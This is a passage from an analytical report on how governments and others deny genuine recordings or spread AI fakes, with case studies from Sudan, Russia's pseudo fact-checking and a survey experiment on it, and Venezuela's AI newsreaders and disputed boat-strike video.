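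Many of the other reasons had little to do with the audio. Calls for Ardol to stand by his words made up 23.4%, and personal distrust of him 16.4%. One commenter wrote that people had long known his true nature, so the recording hardly mattered, and a few thought he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking.

The technical argument was sound at the time. In 2024, a Sudanese AI researcher told African Arguments that cloned voices speaking Sudanese dialects still had a robotic tone that inexperienced listeners could hear. The argument weakens as the tools improve, and the main obstacle for a politician who tried the same denial today would be his own reputation.

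Mohamed treats the recording as authentic, citing unspecified public investigations and the African Arguments article. In that article, the researcher Mohamed Suliman presents the episode as an example of the liar's dividend but doesn't describe any test of the audio. Suliman was also one of the two sources Mohamed interviewed. The published case against Ardol therefore depends heavily on the details that listeners noticed, which are fairly persuasive for 2023.

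### Al-Burhan's cloned voice

In March 2024, Jonny Gould, whom Mohamed describes as an Israeli news presenter, posted a recording in which al-Burhan seemed to order the killing of civilians and the occupation of their homes. Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. The recording had about 230,000 views, and several well-known Sudanese politicians shared it.

Mohamed also classified 106 of the most-liked comments under this post. This time 82.1% distrusted it and 9.4% believed it. AI or fabrication made up only 10.3% of the reasons for distrust, which works out at about 15 of the 87 sceptical comments, so the high level of distrust does not show that the public is good at spotting deepfakes. Distrust of the source made up 37%. Commenters saw Gould as an ignorant outsider, or accused him of spreading propaganda for Israel or taking money from the RSF or the United Arab Emirates. Another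 19.2% disputed facts, such as his description of al-Burhan as head of the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan.

About 24 of the sceptics rejected Gould's account of the recording but accepted the recording itself, or at least didn't question it. They count as sceptics because Mohamed's "distrusting" label covers the whole post, including the caption. One argued that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned stood near military sites and that the RSF would bomb them anyway, so the army might as well use them. Together with the ten people who believed the post, these sceptics bring the share of commenters who left the forged order unchallenged to about a third.

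Mohamed concludes that the public's apparent resistance gives "a misleading sense of safety". The same recording might have done much better if a Sudanese account that army supporters trusted had posted it with a more sympathetic caption.

Another fake from that month did find a receptive audience. To demonstrate how easy fakes were to make, Obai Alsadig created a recording of RSF leaders and civilian politicians plotting a coup. He told African Arguments that it was sarcastic, with weak dialogue, but well-known journalists and national television shared it.

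### What the comments can show

Mohamed used the most-liked comments to get a representative sample, but those comments reflect what is popular among the people responding to a post, who are likely to be opponents when the post is a disgraced politician's denial. Someone who thought Ardol might be telling the truth had little to gain by saying so there. Mohamed acknowledges that people who comment may be more political than those who only read. The study also excluded profane comments, which probably removed some of Ardol's angriest critics.

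The commenters are also a narrow group because they have internet access. CDAC Network's *Flooding the zone* (2026) found that even local aid workers had extremely limited access. Comments on X therefore provide little evidence about people who hear rumours from neighbours or on the radio.

Each figure also comes from a single post, and the posts differ in language, date and subject. The eight extra people who believed Gould are too few to show that Sudanese are easier to fool with a deepfake than with a false denial. Mohamed had planned to include a post with authentic footage but reports no results for it. Such a post would have given some idea of how much people distrust any political message in wartime. Mohamed went through the labels three times but reports no independent check by a second person.

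A public comment may also differ from what its writer believes. According to Sudan Tribune, Sudan's General Intelligence Service runs online platforms to track suspected collaborators, and military intelligence detained one family at a checkpoint because they had lost their identity papers. Someone living under army control who believed the al-Burhan recording had good reason to keep quiet about it, while making fun of Ardol was presumably safer.

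Mohamed attributes much of the distrust to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. This is plausible, but a neutral person would also give little weight to a denial from a man with a reputation for lying. To separate bias from ordinary caution, a researcher would have to show people the same denial from politicians they liked and disliked, as Schiff and colleagues did in the United States.

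### Hemedti's recordings

Hemedti's whereabouts were unknown for much of 2023, and army supporters began to say he was dead. On 22 May the RSF released a voice message from him. A forensic note, *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023), reports that the public was divided and that some people were convinced he was already buried and the voice was AI-generated.

The detection company DeepMedia judged the recording authentic with 98% confidence. But its software had not been trained on several voice-cloning tools, and it could not detect spliced pieces of old speeches, which can be used to fake a new speech by a dead person without AI. A second company, Medex Forensics, found stretches of pure digital silence that suggested careful editing. Many genuine speeches are edited, but anyone who already thought Hemedti was dead could take this finding as confirmation.

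Hemedti spoke to his fighters in Khartoum on 28 July 2023, according to a photo caption in Sudan Tribune's *RSF leader threatens military resolution, accuses army of impeding peace* (2024). But he kept releasing audio-only messages, including a 20-minute recording attacking al-Burhan that September (Hendawi, *Sudan's paramilitary chief Mohamed Dagalo attacks Abdel Fattah Al Burhan*, 2023).

Prominent people repeated the rumour that Hemedti had died. Geeska's *How fake news and information blackouts are shaping war Sudan* reports that Sudan's ambassador to Libya announced the death on television, citing personal information. The politician Mubarak al-Fadel announced it several times on Al Jazeera Mubasher and dismissed recordings of Hemedti as "AI fabrications". An X account posing as the RSF also announced the death, in a post viewed more than 1.7 million times. One pro-army commentator analysed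 Hemedti's voice and movements and concluded that he was either an AI-generated robot or a body double who had had plastic surgery.

In December 2023 Hemedti visited Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, who confirmed the meeting on X (Garowe Online's *Sudan RSF leader visits Uganda in first known wartime foreign trip*). Museveni's confirmation was better evidence that Hemedti was alive than another RSF recording would have been.

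The Sudanese army was vaguer than its supporters about whether Hemedti was dead. When he claimed new victories in an audio message in February 2024, the army spokesman's office called the recording "a fabrication" and accused him of "lying", according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese army denies RSF leader claims of fresh victories* (2024). Accusing him of lying implied that he was alive, so the army was probably disputing the victories and not the voice, but people who believed the rumour of his death could easily take the statement to mean that the voice was fake. Two years later Sudan's foreign ministry protested when Museveni received Hemedti again (Citizen Digital's *Sudan slams Uganda for hosting paramilitary chief*), which would make little sense if the ministry thought he was dead.

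Mohamed cites a survey that Beam Reports published in February 2025. Among 378 people who had heard that Hemedti was dead and then saw a genuine video of him alive, 52.6% thought the video was real. The other 47.4% either distrusted it or were unsure, and Mohamed doesn't separate the two. Some of those who distrusted it may have suspected a double rather than a deepfake. People who were certain of his death may never have watched a video. Mohamed doesn't explain how Beam Reports found its respondents, so the figures may not hold for Sudanese in general.

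### Why the rumour did better than the denial

Ardol was asking people who disliked him to believe something that would clear his name, whereas the rumour that Hemedti had died was something its audience wanted to believe. Mohamed suggests that some saw his death as a just punishment for what he had done to the country, and others hoped it would end the war. Many of those who believed the rumour also passed it on, so it is hard to separate the army supporters' campaign from the public's own enthusiasm. Mohamed uses the term "perceived deepfake" for both Ardol's recording and Hemedti's videos, but it fits the videos much better, because hardly any of the commenters thought the recording was a deepfake.

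The model of belief predicts that a distrusted person's denial will fail, as Ardol's did. Hemedti had much the same trouble proving that he was well as the ailing leader in the model. In both Sudanese cases, people rejected what a man they disliked told them, even though this meant trusting a recording in one case and doubting it in the other. Their views of what AI could do also seem to have been flexible. In July 2023, Ardol's critics argued that AI could not imitate a Sudanese conversation. Two months earlier, people who may have included some of those critics had decided that it could imitate Hemedti.

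Wishful thinking probably isn't the whole explanation. In the Beam Reports survey, only 33.1% of 557 people said that the news of Hemedti's death had made them happy. A speech by one man is also easier to fake than a messy conversation among three. In May 2023, it was reasonable to suspect that a commander who had disappeared from view during a war was dead. It was much less reasonable after he had met Museveni, but Mohamed doesn't say when the survey's respondents saw their videos. The rumour had also been repeated for months, while Ardol's denial was a single post.

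According to Sudan Tribune, the campaign was meant to disrupt the RSF's tribal and military base. Those people least wanted to believe that Hemedti was dead, and were the most likely to hear from someone who had seen him alive. The RSF went on to capture the city of Wad Madani in December 2023. One family had stayed there because pro-army pages were celebrating a decisive victory, and woke the next morning to find that the army had withdrawn. That false report was not about Hemedti, but it shows how comforting propaganda can endanger a side's own audience.

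### The videos from El Fasher

In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, in Darfur, and videos of atrocities spread online. A spokesman for Tasis, a political alliance that includes the RSF, said many of them were fabrications by Islamists and that anyone who looked closely could see this (Citizen Digital's *The war in Sudan* (2025), an article that takes the RSF's side). But Human Rights Watch verified videos of RSF fighters celebrating over large numbers of dead (*Sudan mass atrocities in captured Darfur city* (2025)). The BBC also verified footage of dozens of bodies in a university building, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*.

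This denial was harder to reject outright than Ardol's because some of the material was false. DW found AI-generated and misleading clips circulating alongside genuine ones, and debunked a video that supposedly showed the RSF terrorising a mother and her children. The spokesman had disputed "many" videos, not all, so every fake that fact-checkers exposed made him sound more reasonable. Nobody appears to have measured how many Sudanese believed him.

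## Russia, 2023: state fact checks and the refusal to assign blame

Russia denies atrocities on a far larger scale than the RSF does, and it often presents the denials as fact-checks. In the autumn of 2023, researchers ran an experiment on how this pseudo fact-checking affects people living in Russia. The rebuttals made unwelcome news seem less credible. Opponents of the government who read a news story together with a rebuttal also became more willing to say that the war in Ukraine was too complicated to blame on anyone.

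### Fact-checks for an invasion

The Telegram channel War on Fakes appeared on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had 161 subscribers at the end of its first day and more than 625,000 within two weeks, according to DFRLab's *Russian Telegram channel embraces fact-checking tropes to spread disinformation* (2022). It copies the look of independent fact-checkers, including the word "FAKE" in large red letters across disputed images. *War on Fakes and schizofascism*, a Ukrainian account from the Institute of Mass Information, reports that the channel's manifesto blames the West for forcing Russia into an information war and promises objective information to reduce anxiety and panic.

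In *How 'War on Fakes' uses fact-checking to spread pro-Russia propaganda*, written for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, Romero (2022) reviewed War on Fakes articles. He found that many of them tried to shift the blame for atrocities from Russia to Ukraine, and that Russian ministries, embassies and news agencies passed them on. The Institute of Mass Information accepts that some of the stories War on Fakes debunks may really be fakes. A reader who confirms that the channel was right about one of these may then trust it about a massacre, which the reader can't check.

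The format also makes the fact checks more convincing. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) points out that people prefer information that looks professional and seems to have taken effort. War on Fakes and similar channels therefore copy open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material and show their reasoning in detail. An annotated photograph with links under it looks like evidence even to readers who don't open them.

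Television carries the same kind of material. In *It's fake!*, Alyukov and Zavadskaya (2024) say that the state broadcaster Channel One launched a programme called Anti-Fake after the invasion, but that the government had been trying out the tactic since at least 2017. That year the international broadcaster RT added a Factcheck section to its website, according to *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth*, the article that reports the experiment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government set up many more such sites and channels to label criticism of its response as fake.

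In wartime Russia, the state controls television, but many people still come across independent reports on Telegram. Denying unwelcome evidence can draw attention to it, but this matters less if people are going to see it anyway, and the government may gain something by getting its rebuttal in first.

### Bucha

After Ukraine drove the Russian army out of Bucha, a suburb of Kyiv, in March 2022, hundreds of bodies were found there. Russian ministries called the footage of them staged, and others claimed that the bodies were actors or had been moved, according to Matei's *Disinformation as Ground-Shifting in Great-Power Competition* (2025). The Moscow Times' *Fake Fact Checks Seek to Obscure Russian Role in War* (2023) reports that pro-Russian fact-checks also attacked coverage of the shelling of a maternity hospital in Mariupol. Forensic examinations, witnesses and international investigations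 support the accounts of Russian war crimes in Bucha and other recaptured towns, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Kremlin renews rhetoric on Bucha war crimes*.

None of these denials depended on AI. Since the invention of film, governments have been able to dismiss footage of corpses by saying that the corpses are actors. Deepfakes give them another explanation, which is more convenient because they don't have to account for any actors.

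Some Russians took up the denial eagerly. In a 2022 interview with researchers, a pensioner in his early seventies was talking about ordinary life when he suddenly brought up the killings in "Busha or Bucha or wherever it might be". He said he could easily spot fakes and that the arrangement of the bodies gave this one away. He knew almost nothing about the town, but he had learned that argument, which pseudo fact-checkers had spread widely. It fit what he already believed, and Shirikov attributes much of the appeal of Russian propaganda to this kind of fit.

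Other Russians neither accept the denial nor reject it. Interviewers from the Public Sociology Laboratory, a research group, found that many justify not taking a position on the war by pointing to contradictory information, often saying something like "everything is complicated; we do not know the whole truth". A government accused of war crimes can easily tolerate this avoidance of judgement. Interviews can't establish whether fact-checks cause it, however, because people who already prefer not to take a position may cite the fact-checks as a justification.

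### The experiment

*It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth* tested this with 2,949 people across Russia, recruited through online survey panels between 26 September and 2 October 2023. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as one they had predicted.

Every participant read a news story that looked like a Telegram post. The story was about either a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia, took either the government's side or the opposition's, and appeared either alone or with a second post that debunked it from the opposite side. Combining these options made eight groups (a 2 × 2 × 2 design).

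One group, for example, read that the Russian government was responsible for the devastation after the missile attack. Another group read the same story followed by a post in the style of War on Fakes, which called it disinformation. In the reverse case, the story blamed Ukrainian air defences, and the debunking post imitated Provereno.Media, an independent Russian fact-checker. The stories came from an invented channel called Our Town, which had no obvious politics. The researchers included inflation because Russians can compare news about prices with their own shopping, but few can inspect a bombed building in Ukraine.

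Participants then rated how credible the story was and how much they trusted traditional and new media. They also rated how far they agreed that Russia, Ukraine or the West was responsible for the war. Another statement, that the conflict was too complicated to identify the culprit unambiguously, measured judgement avoidance. Because participants rated each statement separately, they could blame Russia and still agree that the matter was too complicated to settle.

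### Credibility and trust

Debunking lowered a story's credibility by 0.25 points on average. The article describes the scale as 1 to 4 in one place and −2 to 2 in another, but the change is modest on either.

The state-style rebuttal of the missile story lowered credibility the most, by 0.47 points, compared with 0.24, 0.17 and 0.16 for the other three debunking posts. The researchers suggest that this rebuttal appealed to national pride by treating criticism of attacks on civilians as an unjust attack on Russia itself. They could not rule out that the post was simply better written or more convincing than the others, because they tested only two topics, with one rebuttal of each kind per topic.

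Independent debunking also worked. People who read a pro-government story and then a rebuttal in the style of Provereno.Media found the story less credible, so honest fact-checkers can still weaken propaganda in an autocracy if people see their work. On average, the posts about inflation did not have a significantly weaker effect than the posts about the war, although the researchers had expected Russians' experience of prices to help them resist debunking.

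Supporters and critics of Putin each tended to find their own side's material more credible, with critics showing the stronger preference. After reading a rebuttal, supporters also changed their ratings of the stories significantly in more cases than critics did. Under the model of belief, state denials should likewise mainly persuade people who trust the state. But supporters made up over 62% of the sample, and an effect of the same size is easier to detect in a larger group.

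As in the American and German experiments, trust in the media did not change. The researchers also analysed a separate Russian survey, in which trust fell among people who read general statements about the problem of disinformation. A government that wants its citizens to distrust all news may therefore do better with broad warnings about fakes than with rebuttals of individual stories. Such warnings could also damage trust in the government's own channels, though it may have less to lose from that than an independent outlet does.

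### Critics who stopped short of blame

Debunking made participants more likely to agree that the conflict was too complicated to identify a culprit. Average agreement rose by 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2, equivalent to about one person in seven moving up by a point. Debunking had no detectable effect on how much participants blamed Russia, Ukraine or the West for the war.

Both state and independent rebuttals of the missile story contributed to the rise. Neither effect was statistically significant alone, though both came close, and the average effect across all debunking posts was significant. This suggests that the contradiction between two posts may matter more than who wrote the rebuttal.

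When the researchers divided participants by political views, they found a significant rise only among critics of the government, whom they identified in four ways.

| Participants | Rise in judgement avoidance |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.15 |
| Critical of Putin | 0.36 |
| Critical of United Russia, the ruling party | 0.43 |
| Support no party in parliament | 0.33 |
| Distrust television | 0.27 |

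The four results are not fully independent, because many of the same people must appear in several rows. For example, nearly two-thirds of those critical of Putin supported no party in parliament.

Debunking may also have affected other participants, even though the result among them was not significant. If it had affected only critics of Putin, they would have had to make up about 42% of the sample to produce the overall rise of 0.15. More than 62% of participants supported him, so critics made up less than 38%. The effect on everyone else was probably small and hard to detect, although these estimates are too rough to prove it.

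The article's abstract describes the uncertainty as preventing critics from blaming the regime for its policies. That goes further than the main results, which show no detectable fall in blame for Russia across the sample. The results are more consistent with people still thinking Russia is responsible but becoming more willing to agree that nobody can be certain. That could still matter a good deal to the government, because people who accept that the truth is unknowable can give that as a reason for doing nothing.

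### Fear, confusion and open minds

The researchers prefer an explanation from the political scientist Lisa Wedeen's study of the Syrian civil war. She described how the regime, civil society and foreign media produced an "avalanche of claims and counterclaims". Wedeen argued that people who opposed the regime, who were also in danger, could easily find "alibis for avoiding commitment to judgment at all" in these conditions.

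She argues that uncertainty can be a relief. A man who is sure that his government is murdering civilians may feel obliged to act, but acting could put him in prison. If he can tell himself that the footage is disputed and the full story unknown, he can stay at home with a clearer conscience, even if he doesn't believe the government's denial. A supporter of the government doesn't need this excuse because he never felt obliged to oppose it, which would explain why the effect appeared mainly among critics.

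Confusion could also explain the effect, since people who read two contradictory posts may not know which to believe. In that case, the researchers argue, the effect should have been similar in all groups or strongest among the undecided, who had no firm opinion to fall back on. It was neither, which counts against confusion as the main cause, though it could still have contributed. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two explanations because they did not measure what participants felt.

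Participants might also have hidden their opinions from the survey. If posts critical of the government had frightened them into giving safe answers, those posts should have led to more judgement avoidance than pro-government ones, and perhaps more professed support for the ruling party. The researchers checked for both patterns and found neither. They still don't completely rule out self-censorship, and in daily life a critic may well give the same excuse for avoiding judgement to himself and to others.

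The researchers considered a more flattering explanation, that critics are open-minded and revise their views when the evidence is mixed. Russian opposition media do sometimes report misconduct by Ukrainian forces, so their audience may be used to complicated accounts of the war. But the same outlets agree that Russia and Putin are responsible for the invasion, so their readers are unlikely to have learned to see that question as open. The researchers add that open-minded critics should have changed their ratings of the news stories more readily than supporters, but they did not. This second argument is weaker because there were many more supporters, which made significant results more likely among them.

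National pride could also play a part, since even Putin's opponents may find it painful to accept that their army kills civilians. This might explain why critics blamed the West more after reading an independent rebuttal of the government's version of the missile attack, although the rebuttal supported their side. The researchers had not predicted this result and do not consider it robust.

### Dissatisfied citizens elsewhere

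*It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth* cites Radnitz, Karceski and Hsiao (2025), who found that dissatisfaction with politics can make accusations of disinformation ineffective. This is consistent with what happened to Mubarak Ardol's denial in Sudan and with the general prediction that distrust of the accuser weakens the liar's dividend.

The results for Russian critics seem to contradict this, but the difference may lie in what the study measured. Critics in Russia also found the state-style rebuttals less credible than supporters did. Their willingness to blame anyone did change, but an accusation could affect that without convincing them. The published figures for critics combine state and independent rebuttals, so they do not show how much effect the state's rebuttals had on their own.

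Another Russian experiment had a more encouraging result for opponents of the government. In *Puncturing the Propaganda Bubble*, 1,176 adults spent four weeks analysing state television's news reports, either alone or alongside more balanced coverage. Two weeks after they finished, they knew more about the news and supported the regime less. Those who had compared the two sources also watched or read more independent media. Their opinion of state media had not changed, so their lower support for the regime does not seem to have come from thinking less of its channels.

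These people had also seen conflicting accounts, but they had weeks to study them at researchers' request. Participants in the debunking experiment saw two posts and then answered questions. Contradictions may lead people to avoid judgement when they only glance at them, as most people scrolling through Telegram probably do, and to think carefully when they have a reason to work through them.

### How far the result reaches

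Nobody in the debunking experiment claimed that anything was AI-made. The posts were text with pictures and links, and were about disputes over who was responsible for an attack or how high inflation was. A claim that a video is a deepfake could have a different effect, particularly on viewers who find the footage more vivid than a written report. The American experiments suggest that video is harder to deny than text, but the German one suggests that people have since become more willing to doubt video.

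The sample also differed from the Russian population. About 61% of participants had some university education, compared with 25.8% in the census, and 92.6% lived in cities. People could refuse to take part, and some of the most frightened critics presumably did. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the groups, but the effect might be larger or smaller among older people in villages who mainly watch television.

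The researchers may have exaggerated the effect by giving the debunking posts more views and thumbs-up reactions than the stories they debunked, although the numbers were low. They probably also reduced it by showing each participant at most one rebuttal, from a source they had never heard of, while a Russian who follows the news may see hundreds from channels they know. The researchers also think emotional television programmes such as Anti-Fake could be more effective than posts. It is equally possible that people become bored with constant debunking, and the researchers recommend testing whether it eventually loses credibility.

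Truthful rebuttals may add to judgement avoidance, which is a problem for those trying to reach Russians from outside. The researchers don't advise giving up on rebuttals, since they did make propaganda less credible. They suggest testing messages before a campaign and confirming true stories where possible, because people share confirmations more often than refutations. Outsiders can't realistically post more rebuttals than the state.

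### A network, a detector and imaginary victories

Russia has since tried to take pseudo fact-checking abroad. In November 2024, at a forum in Russia called "Dialogue on Fakes 2.0", it announced the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN). EDMO's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking* lists the Kremlin-controlled outlets behind the network. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova announced the launch of its website the following April. The name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, an established association of independent fact-checkers (Euronews, 2025).

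The GFCN's founders include the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, which the European Union sanctioned in 2023, partly for operating the War on Fakes website, DW reports. GFCN representatives told Reporters Without Borders that the network's members do not represent states and work out of a "love for the truth", according to RMIT's *The Repost #03* (2025). The director of the International Fact-Checking Network rejected the idea that the network's work was professional fact-checking.

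Zakharova said at the launch that the GFCN's experts were working on the rise of deepfakes, TASS reported. Dialog Regions, one of the GFCN's founders, has its own deepfake detector, Zephyr. In 2025 a video circulated in which Zakharova seemed to comment on meetings the president of Kazakhstan held during the United Nations General Assembly. The foreign ministry called it a deepfake, and TASS then reported that Zephyr had detected altered lip movements and a synthetic voice.

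The ministry's denial may well have been true, but the detector that supported it belonged to a co-founder of the state's fact-checking network, and the state news agency, another co-founder, published the result. In Myanmar the public at least had two detectors that disagreed. A government with its own detector can publish the results that suit it and withhold the rest, and outsiders can't learn much from a verdict if they can't test the tool on the same video.

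Russian officials do encounter fabricated videos. In February 2026, authorities in Ingushetia, a republic in the Caucasus, said someone had replaced the sound in a genuine television report about fraud, probably using AI, to stir up trouble with neighbouring North Ossetia. The channel whose broadcast the video imitated also denied any involvement, according to Dosh's *Ingushetia has labeled a video about "desecration of Ossetian graves" a fake*. True denials like this can make later denials easier to believe.

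Confirmed cases of Russian officials calling genuine footage AI-made are harder to find. The older claim that the evidence was staged may still work well enough for these officials. RBC-Ukraine reports that in late October 2025, around the time of the third Dialogue on Fakes forum, the Kremlin was again calling the Bucha massacre a fake.

There is better evidence of the opposite deception, in which Russians pass off AI-made footage as genuine. In the summer of 2026 a pro-war Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers published a video supposedly of Russian soldiers capturing a settlement in Ukraine. GeoConfirmed, which works out where war footage was filmed, called it the first known use of AI to simulate a Russian territorial gain, according to The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*. By November the Financial Times was reporting that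 several Russian units had made such videos of towns they did not control (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026)).

Some of these fakes seem to have deceived, or at least embarrassed, the army's own leadership. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* cites a source who said in July 2026 that a senior general had dismissed a regimental commander and a battalion commander after their unit published AI-altered footage of a supposed success in the Kharkiv region. Officers in the army fear reporting failure, and AI gives them an easy way to report success instead. Their superiors, like everyone else who watches Russian military videos, then have trouble telling real footage from fake, and may come to doubt units that really did take a village.

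## Venezuela, 2023–2026: AI-generated newsreaders and a disputed strike video

Russian soldiers used AI to show victories that had not happened. In February 2023, someone used AI-generated newsreaders with American accents to make similarly false claims of success about Venezuela's economy. Venezuelan journalists later used AI newsreaders to avoid arrest. In September 2025, a Venezuelan minister dismissed genuine US footage of a deadly strike as AI-generated. Within nine days, the government was accusing the United States of murder over the same strike.

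### American voices for the Venezuelan economy

The newsreaders appeared on House of News, an English-language YouTube channel with Spanish subtitles. One asked whether Venezuela was really "such a poor country", according to AFP's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023). Another said that a baseball tournament in Caracas had brought in $10 million from tickets and $7 million from food, El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023) reports. No official figures supported those amounts. Annual inflation was about 350% at the time.

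The presenters were avatars from Synthesia, a London company. A customer typed a script and chose a face from a catalogue of avatars based on paid actors, and the software generated a voice and moved the lips to match. The Irish Times (2023) reports that a video could be ready within ten minutes. A subscription cost a few dollars a month.

The state television channel VTV played the baseball report, and its presenter Barry Cartaya told viewers that people were discussing the figures "in the United States and a large part of Latin America". The figures had apparently come from Venezuela. Nisos' *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023), an investigation by a private intelligence company, found that a marketing specialist named Pablo Jose Navas had posted a video with the same wording and statistics several days before House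 of News did. VTV had thus presented a Venezuelan's figures to Venezuelans as foreign news. For the price of a software subscription, it had what looked like the kind of outside witness that Ali Bongo's government in Gabon had badly needed.

Nisos considers Navas the likely creator of the channel. The shared script is good evidence, although someone else could have copied it. The similar logos Nisos also cites are much weaker evidence. Navas's employer had held at least three contracts with a state mining company, but Nisos found no direct link between the channel and the government. Maduro joked about the accusation, saying "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence," and imitated a robot. Cazadores de Fake News, the Venezuelan fact-checking group that exposed the avatars, was more confident than Nisos that the state was behind them.

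After about a week, the press reported that the newsreaders were AI-generated. A Synthesia employee came across one of the videos on Twitter, and the company banned the customer. In March YouTube suspended five accounts, including House of News. Synthesia then prohibited all news-style videos and said it would watermark its output.

House of News had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, but somebody had also paid to run the videos as adverts on TikTok, and view counts don't show whether people believed what they saw. María Virginia Marín, the head of ProBox, a group that monitors Venezuelan social media, thought the videos could be very persuasive. She said that when an apparent foreign reporter describes a boom you can't see, you may wonder whether "perhaps it does exist and you're just outside of it".

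Her argument is stronger than it may sound, because people know what they can afford but not how full the beach hotels are. In the Russian debunking experiment, too, people's own experience of prices did not clearly protect them. Nisos, however, judged that House of News had no significant influence. Neither Marín nor Nisos cites any measurement of opinion, so there is no evidence that the videos persuaded anyone.

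### Newsreaders the police could not arrest

In July 2024 Maduro claimed re-election, although audits of the ballots showed he had lost, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024) reports that within about three weeks the authorities had detained nine journalists and charged four with terrorism. Anyone who presented the news on camera was easy to identify.

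Connectas, a Colombia-based network of investigative journalists, responded with two AI presenters, La Chama ("the girl") and El Pana ("the friend"). Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024) describes El Pana sitting on a stool in a flannel shirt and chinos as he delivers the headlines. According to Lejeune and Seymour, Connectas and 11 other independent media organisations used the pair to present short videos of verified news on social media. They called the project Operación Retuit (Operation Retweet).

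An avatar protects only the presenter. Someone still has to talk to witnesses, and the police can still look for that person. But while a written report can omit the byline, a newscast normally needs a face and a voice, and the avatars supplied both.

Daepp and colleagues classify AI propaganda partly by whether its makers hide the AI or make it obvious. House of News hid it, and the channel collapsed once people found out. Connectas said openly that El Pana was artificial, so there was nothing to expose. His credibility came from the news organisations behind him. In a later video described by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, one of the two avatars says the editors wanted to use the trust that media outlets were willing to place in the pair.

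One drawback is that an invented presenter is easy to copy. The government could have made its own El Pana and had him read false news, and no real person could have come forward to deny saying it. Connectas and its partners could have disowned the copy, but that would have helped only viewers who knew which accounts were theirs.

Opponents of other governments have used AI in similar ways. In Belarus, the exiled opposition put forward a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar as a "candidate" in the 2024 parliamentary election, because the police could not jail it. In Pakistan, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan played a speech in a clone of his voice at an online rally in December 2023.

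### A strike that Washington had announced

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing all 11 men aboard. President Trump said they belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and posted a short aerial video of the boat exploding. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied on Telegram that the video was made with AI.

As proof, he posted an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini, translated in CiberCuba's *Maduro's regime denies the authenticity of the video showing the attack*. According to the answer, the use of AI was "very likely" because the explosion looked "almost cartoonish" and the water looked unnatural. The answer also listed the word "UNRATED" on the footage as a suspicious sign, but that may have been a misreading of "UNCLASSIFIED", a common marking on military video.

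Reuters's initial checks, including one with a manipulation detection tool, found no evidence of manipulation, but the agency was still verifying the video (Stewart, Ali and Holland, 2025). Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity expert, told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that without the original file, nobody could tell whether the video had been manipulated. Gemini's answer was much weaker evidence than Reuters's checks. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a government that wants a convenient verdict on a video no longer needs its own detector, like Russia's Zephyr.

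The person who calls a recording fake is usually the one it incriminates. Here the attackers had published the recording themselves and were boasting about it, so Venezuela's motive for denying it isn't obvious. In his post, Ñáñez accused the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, of lying to Trump and trying to stain Trump's hands with blood. Denying the attack may therefore have let Maduro avoid responding to it and keep treating Trump as a man misled by his advisers. Ñáñez may also have simply believed the chatbot.

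Other officials did not keep to his account. On 3 September the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, called the strike an "illegal massacre" on his television programme, according to Atlas News' *J006-VENEZUELA REACCIONES DIOSDADO CABELLO SOBRE LANCHA* (2025). Latin Times (2025) reports that he called it "fake news" a day later, and he also told VTV that the footage appeared to be AI-generated. On 11 September he changed his account again, saying that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people", according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. He said officials had made inquiries and found families looking for their missing relatives.

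Those families had already contradicted the government in public. Eight of the dead came from San Juan de Unare, a fishing town on the north-eastern coast, and by 4 September their relatives and friends were posting photographs and farewells on TikTok. El Pitazo (2025), an independent Venezuelan news site, reported that they rejected the claim that the video was AI-generated. They could do so without detection software because they knew who had not come home. The government could hardly keep calling the strike a fabrication while accusing Washington of murdering Venezuelans, and the murder accusation was more useful to it.

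Local knowledge also helped identify the dead. Garcia Cano (2025), who investigated the strikes for the Associated Press, reports that relatives of Luis Martínez, a local crime boss, recognised him in a photograph of a mutilated body that had washed ashore in Trinidad. The body was wearing his favourite watch. A forger could easily use AI to produce a picture of a body on a beach, but would have had to know about the watch to include it.

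Relatives spoke to Garcia Cano anonymously because they feared the smugglers, the Venezuelan government and the Trump administration. One said, "I want an answer, but who can I ask?" Relatives had shared news of the deaths in vague posts so that the Venezuelan authorities wouldn't notice.

She wrote in November that Venezuela had yet to acknowledge that the strikes had killed any of its citizens, which seems to conflict with what Cabello had said in September. The explanation may be that nothing official followed his speech, since Martínez's family had heard nothing from the government. At the end of November, Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, announced an investigation, according to Reuters' *Venezuela's National Assembly to investigate US boat strikes* (2025). The Cuban state agency Prensa Latina (2025) reports that he had met relatives of the dead and promised to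 establish how many Venezuelans the strikes had killed.

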